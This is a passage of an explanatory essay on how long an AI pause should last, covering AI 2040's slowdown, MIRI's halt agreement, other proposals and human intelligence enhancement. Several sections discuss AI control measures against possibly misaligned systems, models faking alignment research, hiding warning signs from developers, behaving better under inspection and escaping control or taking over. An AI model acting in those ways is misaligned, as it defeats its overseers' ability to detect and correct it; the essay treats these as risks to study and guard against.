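Handing over these powers doesn't have to lead straight to superintelligence. Alexander explains that aligning a superintelligence is harder than aligning the expert-level systems that take over in 2040. The scenario has superintelligence follow the handover within the year only to keep the story moving. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that time.

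### The alignment work in each stage

The first job is to make AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned, an approach researchers call control. Developers keep the systems in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the guarded systems do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. People also test the defences by attacking them, with help from AI systems playing the part of misaligned ones. To learn what a hostile system could do, they study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the slowdown holds AI capabilities at the level of top human experts.

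Next, researchers try to make these systems honest and cooperative, using interpretability, better data and redesigned training. They also use whatever help they can safely get from systems they don't yet trust. Success at this stage would mean only that the systems were doing their best at alignment research instead of faking it. They might still behave badly in some situations.

AI takes over most of the research only after this point. Alexander expects tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In the best case, the result would be a new, more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction, which would come close to the theory standard. Meanwhile, people would have to decide which values the systems should have and how far they should obey governments.

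Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, or 100 billion researcher-years of work every year. In Cotton-Barratt's model, they would pass even the upper bound of 50 million researcher-years in less than five hours. The amount of labour hardly matters at this scale, which is a reason to doubt that the model applies. The time would be spent making the AIs trustworthy, waiting for experiments, and letting people understand the results.

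Five years allows less progress by those measures. If each research step took a year of thinking and a year of experiments, researchers would complete two steps in that time without AI, and four with AI that made only the thinking 100 times as fast. If half of the work depended on human judgement, researchers could do at most ten years' worth of ordinary research during the hold.

### Why about a decade

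Kokotajlo is confident that a few months would be too short, partly because tests can miss a system that hides its goals. Developers might also change the basic design of AI several times on the way to superintelligence, and have to stop and repeat training runs after finding a problem. Safety measures can add time too, for instance if they need more computing power and so slow training.

He is much less sure how long would be enough. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did all the research. He finds it plausible that aligned AI researchers could finish in "a few years", if people managed to build ones as numerous and fast as he imagines. These estimates are his judgements, not results from a model of alignment research.

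Alexander's reasons for a decade are mostly reasons not to take longer:

- The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have.
- A secret project using the roughly 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find might reach superintelligence after something over a decade.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too modest to track.
- While the world waits, it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

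Only the second comes with a calculated figure, and the last two allow for several decades. The ten years are therefore closer to an estimate of how long an agreement could safely last than of how long the research would take. AI 2040 expresses the hope that AI can finish the research within that time.

This is also why AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* doesn't propose freezing AI in 2029. It calls a complete halt Plan S, and says that even a well-run version might collapse into another dangerous race within about a decade. The world would then have used up its time without the help of expert-level AI. *AI 2040* would prefer Plan S if the agreement were expected to be stable and more capable AI were expected to add more danger than help. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

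### How many of the years are for alignment

Plan A also needs time for other aims, such as spreading power. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could end up doing most of the world's work with AI whose values they had chosen in private. Plan A requires companies to publish their research methods, though not their models, and the leaders' slower pace lets dozens of others catch up.

The public also needs time to adjust. In the scenario, AI takes most white-collar jobs, and the US government pays every citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo expects AI advice to help people adapt faster, but they would still think at their usual speed, so politics and culture couldn't keep up with the technology.

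The decade can be roughly divided by what each stage is for. Equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop, and an agreement for any purpose would need it. The slow climb in the early 2030s does the most to spread power and give the public time to adjust. It also helps alignment, because researchers can test their controls on each new level of capability before going further. The hold is mainly for alignment, though the public continues to adjust during it.

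On this division, alignment directly accounts for about five years, plus some part of the climb. If only alignment mattered, countries could let AI reach the level of top experts in 2030 and hold it there for five years, until 2035. But they would have had little time to prepare the controls the hold depends on, so this would probably shorten the slowdown by less than five years.

The aims can also conflict. More computing power helps AI do research and makes people richer, but it would make a renewed race much faster. Kokotajlo estimates that if the agreement failed, the race might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. AI 2040 therefore proposes that countries be able to destroy any data centres built since the agreement. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. Each country could quickly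 seize the other's data centres, so the owner would destroy its chips before that happened.

### A slowdown with no end date

A proposal posted to an online forum in 2026 would slow AI far more than Plan A's climb does, but never stop it. A year's progress at the 2025 pace would take five to ten years. Governments would impose this limit as soon as they could and keep it until superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence were two years away at the 2025 pace, the slowdown would extend that to 10 to 20 years.

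Anyone who plans a pause has to decide when AI is dangerous enough to stop and when alignment is good enough to restart. A continuous slowdown avoids the second decision because development never stops. It also gives researchers slightly stronger models to study as they go, which partly answers Belrose's worry that they would run out of things to learn. A slowdown also has no planned restart at which developers could suddenly use years of accumulated chips, although capabilities could still jump if the limit collapsed.

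However, someone still has to decide whether it is safe to proceed. At a fixed pace, AI passes the level of top experts on schedule, whether or not anyone knows how to align more capable systems. If that last stretch equals one year of progress at the 2025 pace, it would last five to ten years, about as long as the hold in *AI 2040* or longer. Unlike the slowdown, though, the hold continues if researchers haven't finished. Governments could require each step to be shown to be safe, but then they would again have to judge when to proceed.

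They would also have to choose the right pace and measure it. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in algorithms, and a limit on benchmark scores would need benchmarks that stay difficult. Kokotajlo mentions that METR had largely stopped publishing results from its best-known test because models had become too good at it. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing roughly twice as fast as it did in 2025. If that is right, the company would have to slow down by a factor of 10 to 20.

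### Disputes about the length

A ten-year slowdown looks too long to anyone who expects AI to do alignment research quickly. Even Kokotajlo's estimate of a "few years" is shorter than the full delay. If advanced AI could cure diseases sooner, waiting would also delay those cures.

That drawback is smaller than it seems, because Plan A delays superintelligence but not all useful AI. In the scenario, expert-level systems are curing diseases by the mid-2030s. The hold can also end early if the research goes well. Alexander reports that the authors consider the whole schedule provisional and would recommend moving faster or slower if the evidence supported it.

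A long hold has its own danger, because billions of possibly misaligned systems would be at work throughout it. Even if the chance that some of them escaped control with disastrous results were only 2% a year, it would be nearly 10% over five years. This is a good reason to end the hold once the research is finished, but not sooner, because the next step would be to build something that the controls couldn't contain at all.

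Others think a decade is too short. One commenter on *AI 2040* suspects that researchers may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. A member of the Lightcone team, which helped to produce the scenario, would rather try to gain more than 25 years with a full halt. As an alternative, the same team member suggests restricting the supply of chips instead of trying to hold back algorithms. With fewer chips for experiments, researchers would find better algorithms more slowly. The team member thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

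Plan A lets the hold continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. That helps only partly, because permission to continue doesn't make the agreement last. AI 2040 itself argues that after about a decade the agreement becomes fragile and secret projects become dangerous. The option of waiting until 2100 doesn't help much either, because it becomes safer only after people have handed the most dangerous powers to aligned AI, which assumes they have already aligned the expert-level systems. If alignment needs a theory that neither people nor those systems can find by the early 2040s, Plan A has no safe way to provide more time.

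Many readers object that the plan needs too much to go right. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* identifies several assumptions: that training dangerous AI will continue to need large numbers of chips, that inspectors can prove a data centre isn't secretly training models, and that alignment research benefits from a controlled increase in AI capabilities. Each affects the slowdown's length. For example, if it became possible in 2034 to train dangerous AI on small clusters, the slowdown would fail before the hold began.

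Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that the plan is unlikely, as their 5–20% estimate shows. But any detailed story is improbable. Ten independent steps that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all happening. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) replies that other proposals haven't faced the same test, because nobody has publicly worked through them in nearly as much detail, and a vague plan can hide its difficulties. That is a fair defence of writing the scenario, but it doesn't make a ten-year slowdown any easier to achieve. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead, about twice Greenblatt's earlier figure of 7%, which covered only AI seizing power.

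The starting date is now a more pressing problem than the length. In the scenario, AI companies haven't fully automated even coding by 2028. Kokotajlo said in July that events would probably move a bit faster than that, and his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In the later forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who include several of the scenario's authors, full automation of AI research is likely in 2027. An agreement in 2029 could then come after AI has passed the level at which it is supposed to stop. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario before its release, had advised the authors to leave out the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040.

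The argument for a ten-year slowdown would also hold for a different decade, provided the slowdown begins before AI surpasses top experts. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that regulating American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress.

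## The decades-long halt proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement for a complete halt, the course that *AI 2040* calls Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until it can advance without risking catastrophe, which the paper says could take decades. The coalition would need to include nearly every country, or be able to restrain those that stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by only the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their revised version, published in July 2026, gives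 the same reasons for a long halt.

### What would stop and what would continue

The main limit is on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
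| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Over 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned |

The limit is much lower than the one in the 2023 open letter. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations, over ten times the new limit. Algorithms have improved since then, so a model trained at the limit today would be more capable than that comparison suggests.

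To enforce the limit, countries would move every group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. With that many, a developer would need a week to reach the level at which monitoring begins and two years to reach the banned level. As in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, countries could use force against a forbidden project as a last resort.

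People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop AI for particular jobs such as driving cars or diagnosing disease.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research, which they call "normally a bad idea", mainly because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working. The MIRI Technical Governance Team later suggested that one form of this progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Somebody might also find a different way of building AI that needs few chips. The ban would therefore cover better general-purpose training methods, ways of training across scattered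 computers, and more efficient AI chips.

One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so an agreement signed today would probably need those extra controls from the start.

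### Why the authors plan for decades

Scher and colleagues do not estimate how long alignment would take. They argue that experts disagree widely about how hard it is, so "we should prepare to pause for a long time" in case it needs more work than people expect. Leaders could still end the halt early if they came to believe a shorter one was acceptable. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They add that even if alignment turns out to be easy, governments will probably want at least some years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

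Cotton-Barratt's model partly supports this argument. In the main example, 2,000 unaided researchers would have a 16% chance of solving alignment in five years, 32% in twenty and 44% in fifty. The twenty-year figure would double to 64% if existing AI made the researchers ten times as productive, or if the field kept growing by 21% a year, though that growth would mean about 90,000 researchers by the end. The chance of success could therefore depend as much on how governments used the halt as on its length.

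One critic of the draft says it doesn't clearly distinguish between decades being necessary and decades possibly being necessary. The critic accepts only the second claim, which is also the most that the argument from uncertainty can support.

Preparing for a long halt has drawbacks even if the halt turns out to be short. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and governments could compensate by lowering the limits on computing power. In twenty years it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion, which no such limit could offset. The research ban is therefore much more important for a halt of decades than for one of a few years, but it would restrict researchers from the first day. A short halt without the ban would still be vulnerable to a sudden advance like the transformer.

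### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of successfully solving problems in the field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
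- A globally monitored project is ready to continue development cautiously.

Governments could add conditions of their own, for instance about unemployment.

The coalition would hold a review conference every three years, but only the United States and China, acting together, could amend the agreement. If one of them thought alignment was solved and the other did not, the halt would continue. The coalition's technical body could ease the halt gradually by raising the limits on training, unless either country vetoed the change. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

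The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also describes a worse ending. Leaders who suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

Some supporters of Plan A say that the draft offers no real way to end the halt, because it would slow alignment research by denying researchers more capable AI and plenty of computing power. They argue that if alignment can be solved fairly soon, this delay could waste the most useful years of the halt.

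Under the draft, the coalition could exempt safety evaluations from the limits, and much alignment research would not need an exemption. For example, each training run in the experiment by Chen and colleagues lasted about half an hour on one chip. If the chip was an H100, a run used less than a five-thousandth of the computation at which monitoring begins. Researchers could also continue to study the most capable existing models.

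Work at larger scales would be harder. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only approved techniques, so anyone with a new way to train honest models would have to persuade the coalition to approve it before testing it on a large model. Officials would often struggle to tell alignment research from capability research. Training on human feedback, for example, was partly a safety technique but also made chatbots far more useful. One coauthor has admitted that the team doesn't yet have good answers about the details of the research restrictions.

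Scher and colleagues' more basic reply is that critics expect too much from advanced AI. They accept that AI might be able to automate alignment research if companies were much more cautious than they are now. But early systems might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to be confident either that the systems were aligned or that they could get useful work from misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this research "an irresponsible gamble".

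A defender of the draft argues that the coalition could end the halt by approving more capable models once researchers had good evidence that they were safe, and that specifying the evidence now would be guesswork. A supporter of Plan A replied that this would amount to Plan A. That is largely true, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about how to end the halt than about what evidence to require first. Supporters of Plan A would go ahead if they could contain a system that might be misaligned, while MIRI wants much more confidence that the alignment methods work.

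The draft's conditions are too vague to show how long the halt would last. Scher and colleagues don't say how many years of success would be enough, or what proportion of experts would have to agree.

### A public statement with conditions and a plan for twenty years

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also sets conditions instead of a length. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, a single sentence that would ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that its development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement, unlike the 2023 letter, does not ask for a temporary pause. Scher and colleagues now present their agreement as an example of how such a ban could work in practice.

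More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Not specifying a length probably made it easier to assemble such a broad coalition, since people who would want very different pauses could all sign.

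A ban with these conditions could last longer than any of the fixed-length proposals. In 2023, Belrose put the chance of catastrophe from alignment failures at 1–2%, while Yudkowsky expects catastrophe almost regardless of what developers do with current methods. Scientists who disagree this much are unlikely to reach a consensus soon. The public could also refuse its consent after researchers had solved alignment, for instance out of fear for jobs.

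ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, sets out a three-phase plan for avoiding human extinction in *A Narrow Path*. The first phase would create national laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. The second would create international institutions to keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between countries. The third would do the scientific work needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

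ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, explains the 20-year figure in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He calls it "essentially a forcing function" because policymakers with a number to meet have to ask whether a set of measures would hold off superintelligence for that long, instead of whether it would help a little. He chose 20 years because governments are slow, agreements are complicated, and large projects usually take longer than planned. He thinks people could finish sooner if everything went quickly, and says others consider 20 years too short.

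The twenty years are therefore a standard for designing laws, not an estimate of how long alignment would take. Miotti agreed with his interviewer that, in principle, the ban should last until people had solved the problem.

The plan may also leave less than twenty years for research. Miotti wants a science that can measure intelligence and predict an AI's abilities before anyone builds it, much as physicists needed thermometers before they could make precise predictions about heat. That is close to the theory standard, but *A Narrow Path* leaves this work to the last phase. If the institutions took ten years to build and the research started only afterward, ten years would remain for it.

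### Why three hundred years might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance to learn from failed attempts matters more than the number of years. In 2025 they published a book on the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the book's website, says that people probably wouldn't have much trouble with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But if they had three hundred years to develop a theory and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, they would "very likely converge on the wrong answer".

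This is a surprisingly optimistic view of the research itself. If the field stayed at its current size, assumed here to be 2,000 people, a century of work would total 200,000 researcher-years, a small fraction of Dearnaley's estimate for Apollo. The hundred years is only a round figure, but it implies that people can solve the problem. The two authors see the danger as the one Yudkowsky described in 2023, that nobody would survive a serious mistake to learn from it.

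Their example is from astronomy. By the year 500, they write, scholars had settled on the theory that the Sun goes around the Earth, and most scholars still rejected the opposite theory when Copernicus proposed it in the sixteenth century. Scientists began to change their minds after Galileo built a telescope and saw moons going around Jupiter, which showed that not everything circles the Earth. More than a thousand years of thought had produced a false consensus, which they gave up only when the evidence became hard to ignore. In alignment, the equivalent of Galileo's discovery would be a superintelligence taking over the planet.

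Astronomers before Galileo did test their theory by predicting where the planets would appear in the sky, and the predictions were fairly good. The theory survived because it passed the tests they were able to do. This part of the history strengthens the argument, because a theory of alignment could likewise pass every test on today's models and still be wrong about a superintelligence.

Other parts of the history count against it. In 1609, the year before Galileo announced Jupiter's moons, Johannes Kepler published his finding that the planets move in ellipses around the Sun. He had worked this out from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations. A better analysis of existing evidence can therefore overturn a false consensus, or at least show that it is wrong. Alignment researchers also know in advance that they may be fooling themselves, and they could pay people to look for mistakes in the accepted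 theory.

A later case shows how unpredictable the result can be. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to predict an unseen planet from oddities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. He then predicted another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist. Newton's theory is slightly wrong so close to the Sun, and nobody understood why until Einstein. Before anyone looked for the planets, the two predictions had seemed about equally trustworthy.

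The argument matters for the length of a pause because it separates two probabilities:

chance of success = chance that researchers agree on a solution × chance that the solution is right

A longer pause makes researchers more likely to agree on a solution to alignment. If it doesn't also make their solution more likely to be correct, the chance of success can't rise above the chance that an agreed solution is correct. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of agreeing within 30 years, but only 40% of such agreements would be correct. The chance of success is then 36%, and waiting forever would raise it only to 40%. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no length of pause is enough by itself. Researchers would also have to use the time to make their answers more reliable, or find a way to survive a mistake.

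### Partial tests and engineering that worked the first time

Many alignment researchers reply that developers can get some of the missing retries by working with weaker systems. Anthropic describes a process in which developers look for signs of misalignment, correct the training and try again until the system appears well aligned. They keep monitoring it after release and return to an earlier step if they see serious warning signs. Anthropic thinks this process is fairly likely to succeed after a reasonably small number of attempts.

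This reply is strong for failures that appear before AI is dangerous, and researchers have found plenty of those so far. During a halt, they could also test predictions about how AI changes as it becomes more capable. For example, they could develop a theory using small models and check whether it predicts the behaviour of much larger ones that already exist. The test would be fairer if the researchers did not already know how the larger models behaved.

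Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that applying such lessons to a superintelligence always depends on an untested theory of how minds change before they reach that level. They also point out that no laboratory can fully imitate the situation of an AI that really could take over. Researchers can stage a fake chance, but a very capable AI might recognize that it is fake. Anthropic's process ends when the warning signs disappear, which would also happen if a model had learned to hide them.

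Small steps reduce this problem but don't remove it. If each new model differed only slightly from the last, a theory would be less likely to fail at each step. At some point, though, one of the models would be the first that could defeat its developers. Even if each of 20 steps carried only a 1% risk of disaster, the total risk would be about 18%. A complete halt, by contrast, rules out intermediate models, so the eventual jump could be larger.

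Another reply is that engineers sometimes succeed at the first full attempt. In 2012 NASA lowered the rover Curiosity onto Mars on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Engineers had tested the parts but could not test the whole landing on Earth, and the landing worked. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima also used a design that nobody had detonated before. These cases show that people don't always need retries at full scale if they understand the underlying science and can test the parts.

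Alignment researchers don't yet have a comparable science. Even engineers who have good physics can miss something when they move to a new scale. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. A misaligned AI might also behave better when it is being inspected, which a rocket can't do. The successes are therefore good evidence against the claim that first attempts always fail, but they give little reason to expect a first attempt at alignment to work.

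Yudkowsky and Soares say only that theories *often* fail on the first try in a new environment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting it above 98%. A substantial risk of a false consensus is easier to defend than near certainty of one, and a long pause would still be valuable despite that risk. If the extra years raised the chance of a correct solution from 20% to 50%, they would be well worth having, though no government should be comfortable with the remaining 50% chance that the solution is wrong.

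The argument is a problem for MIRI's own agreement, whose conditions for ending the halt include a record of success and a consensus among experts. During the halt, researchers could build that record only on systems far weaker than a superintelligence, and the consensus could be the kind of false one that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The same objection applies to the scientific consensus in the 2025 statement. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to produce more intelligent human researchers, who might be better at noticing when an accepted theory is wrong.

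## Waiting for more intelligent human researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can solve alignment, but probably not the people working on it now. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they argue that today's researchers aren't intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Alchemists similarly kept fooling themselves that they could turn lead into gold. Einstein, however, worked out general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before anyone could check it against the clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond him would notice when they were rationalising, and would no longer expect an idea to work when it won't.

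On this view, a pause should last until such people exist and have had time to do the research. They would help mainly by making an agreed solution more likely to be correct. If that likelihood were 80% instead of 40%, the chance of success in the earlier 30-year example would rise from 36% to 72%.

In a post quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Yudkowsky says he no longer believes "this civilization as it stands" would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. Soares thinks alignment is a fairly normal scientific problem, and is pessimistic mainly because so few people work on the hard parts. Both would enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment.

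Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence enhancement, proposes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. That corresponds to an IQ of about 205, which would occur naturally in roughly one person in a trillion, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

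Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Two startups, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, have begun offering such predictions for intelligence.

The expected gain depends on the number of embryos, because the best of ten will usually beat the best of two. It also depends on how much the embryos differ. They are siblings, and *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* puts the genetic variance among siblings at roughly half that of the general population. Finally, it depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Tests on unrelated people can overstate this, because the score partly reflects advantages that whole families share.

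With IQ scaled to a standard deviation of 15 points, the calculation is:

expected gain = best of n × √½ × 15 × within-family effect

Here "best of n" is how many standard deviations the highest of n random draws lies above the average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos. The √½ accounts for the smaller variation among siblings. The within-family effect is how many standard deviations IQ rises when the score rises by one standard deviation.

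Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, in effect assumed that parents could identify every relevant genetic difference between embryos, and that these differences gave siblings a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would then gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Real predictors capture much less of the genetic difference. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a within-family effect of 0.355 for Herasight's predictor, the best published so far, which implies a gain of 5.8 points. An older score that explains 4.9% of the variation in IQ would give 3.6 points.

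| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's ideal | Herasight's predictor | Older score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.2 | 7.6 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. The geneticist Sasha Gusev notes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that even ten healthy embryos is optimistic. He also notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average.

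Better predictors may not help much. Gusev calculates that even the best possible score of this type would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos, so Herasight's score may already be close to the limit. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* puts the limit at 9 points. Herasight's researchers argue in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) that errors in intelligence tests make such estimates too low. They have a commercial interest in the answer, and the journal's *Editor's Note* says publication "is not an endorsement".

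Small IQ gains matter more at the extremes. If 100,000 children each gained 5.8 points and their scores had the usual spread, about 15 would have IQs over 160 instead of 3. A dozen extra brilliant people would be welcome in a field of 2,000, but they would be far below Benson-Tilsen's target and no more intelligent than Einstein.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

The gains could be much larger if scientists could select embryos repeatedly without waiting for each generation to grow up. They would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm in a laboratory, make new embryos and select again. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, but thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes".

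Benson-Tilsen favours a variant that selects among cells in a dish without making embryos in each round. If scientists could make human cells go through meiosis (the division that shuffles genes for eggs and sperm) and keep growing afterwards, this method might raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. With Herasight's predictor, that would add about 53 IQ points (10 × 0.355 × 15). Reaching seven standard deviations in intelligence would require raising the score by about twenty standard deviations, unless the predictor improved.

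Germline editing would instead change genetic variants directly in an embryo, or in a cell that later becomes one. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's update objected that no single gene raises IQ above the normal range. Another replied that many small edits would, and that scientists already knew enough variants to add about 30 IQ points.

Neither route works yet. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell needs the right marks to grow into a healthy baby. Benson-Tilsen says nobody fully understands how to restore them in cells that have been through such procedures, and calls this the main bottleneck.

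The predictions also become less reliable as the changes grow. Researchers fit polygenic scores to data from people who already exist, and nobody knows whether the effects would keep adding up in someone whose score was ten or twenty standard deviations above average. Gusev points to studies in which the same variants seem to raise a child's intelligence when the child carries them but lower it when the parents do. He doesn't think the variants really have opposite effects, but takes the results as a sign that geneticists are missing something. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* also warns that changing one trait can alter others.

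Herasight's comparison of siblings partly addresses these doubts. The score predicted differences between siblings, who share the same parents, about 88% as well as it predicted differences between strangers. That is decent evidence for using the score to choose among ordinary embryos, but weak evidence about how well it would work for genomes unlike any that people have had before.

### Counting the years

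All these methods produce babies, so the pause has to last while they grow up:

years until the method works + pregnancy + growing up and training + research

An optimistic case is 5 + 1 + 20 + 10 = 36 years. If the work began in 2027, the research would end in 2063. Five years is fast for solving the problem of chemical marks and showing that the method is safe. Ten years of research is also short, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect even a large group of enhanced researchers to need years or decades. If the method takes 15 years, growing up and training take 25, and the research takes 20, the total is 15 + 1 + 25 + 20 = 61 years.

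Embryo selection is available now, so using it would skip the first five years of the 36-year wait. After the remaining 31 years, the researchers would be only slightly more able than they would have been without it.

More funding cannot shorten childhood. Gifted children might start research at 16 instead of 20, but caution could easily add more than the four years this saves. If governments wanted to see the first group reach age ten in good health before allowing many more births, most of the researchers would arrive a decade later.

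Public opinion and the law could delay the start too. Many countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that even ordinary polygenic screening isn't standard care, and that professional societies have warned it isn't ready. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* found that about 80% of Americans surveyed approved of screening embryos for cancer or heart disease. But *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which only 13–28% approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say, however, that the public was about as doubtful of IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically.

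The children can't consent to this. Benson-Tilsen accepts that as a real drawback, and suggests that the same methods could make the children unusually healthy. No parent or government could fairly require them to work on alignment, and some would prefer other work. A programme that needed 1,000 researchers might therefore have to begin with several thousand births.

*New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) responds to a reader's objection that AI moves too fast for people who won't start work for 20 to 25 years. It replies that if the danger is spread over 40 to 50 years, getting enhanced researchers ten years sooner would still reduce it noticeably. This is reasonable if AI progress is slow or a pause holds. Without a pause, most of the recent forecasts put superintelligence well before the first enhanced children would finish school. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement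 can't win a race against AI, and say that governments must first shut down the development of more advanced AI.

Even if enhancement failed, ordinary researchers might solve alignment during the wait. In the main example of Cotton-Barratt's model, 2,000 of them working through the first 26 years would have a 35% chance of solving it before any enhanced researchers joined them. Yudkowsky would doubt that anybody could recognise the solution, but someone less pessimistic about present researchers could support the same long pause and treat enhancement as a backup.

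### Changing adult brains

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for a generation to grow up. If a method took ten years to develop and the research took ten more, the total would be 20 years.

The simplest idea is to edit the genes in a living person's brain. This is much harder than editing an embryo, where one edited cell passes its new genes to the whole body. In an adult, the editing molecules would have to reach billions of cells, and the molecules can damage DNA. Many of the genes that affect intelligence have also had their effect by adulthood. Benson-Tilsen puts the "optimistic ceiling" for gains at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

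A gain of that size could still be enough. Someone who started four standard deviations above average and gained three would reach Benson-Tilsen's target, if the gain simply added to their starting level. Adults can also consent, and could already have years of experience in alignment. But nobody has shown that such editing raises intelligence at all.

Electrodes could instead connect distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect would probably need over a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Drugs, brain training and better sleep may help people think at their best, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect them to raise the limit of people's ability.

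### Whole brain emulation

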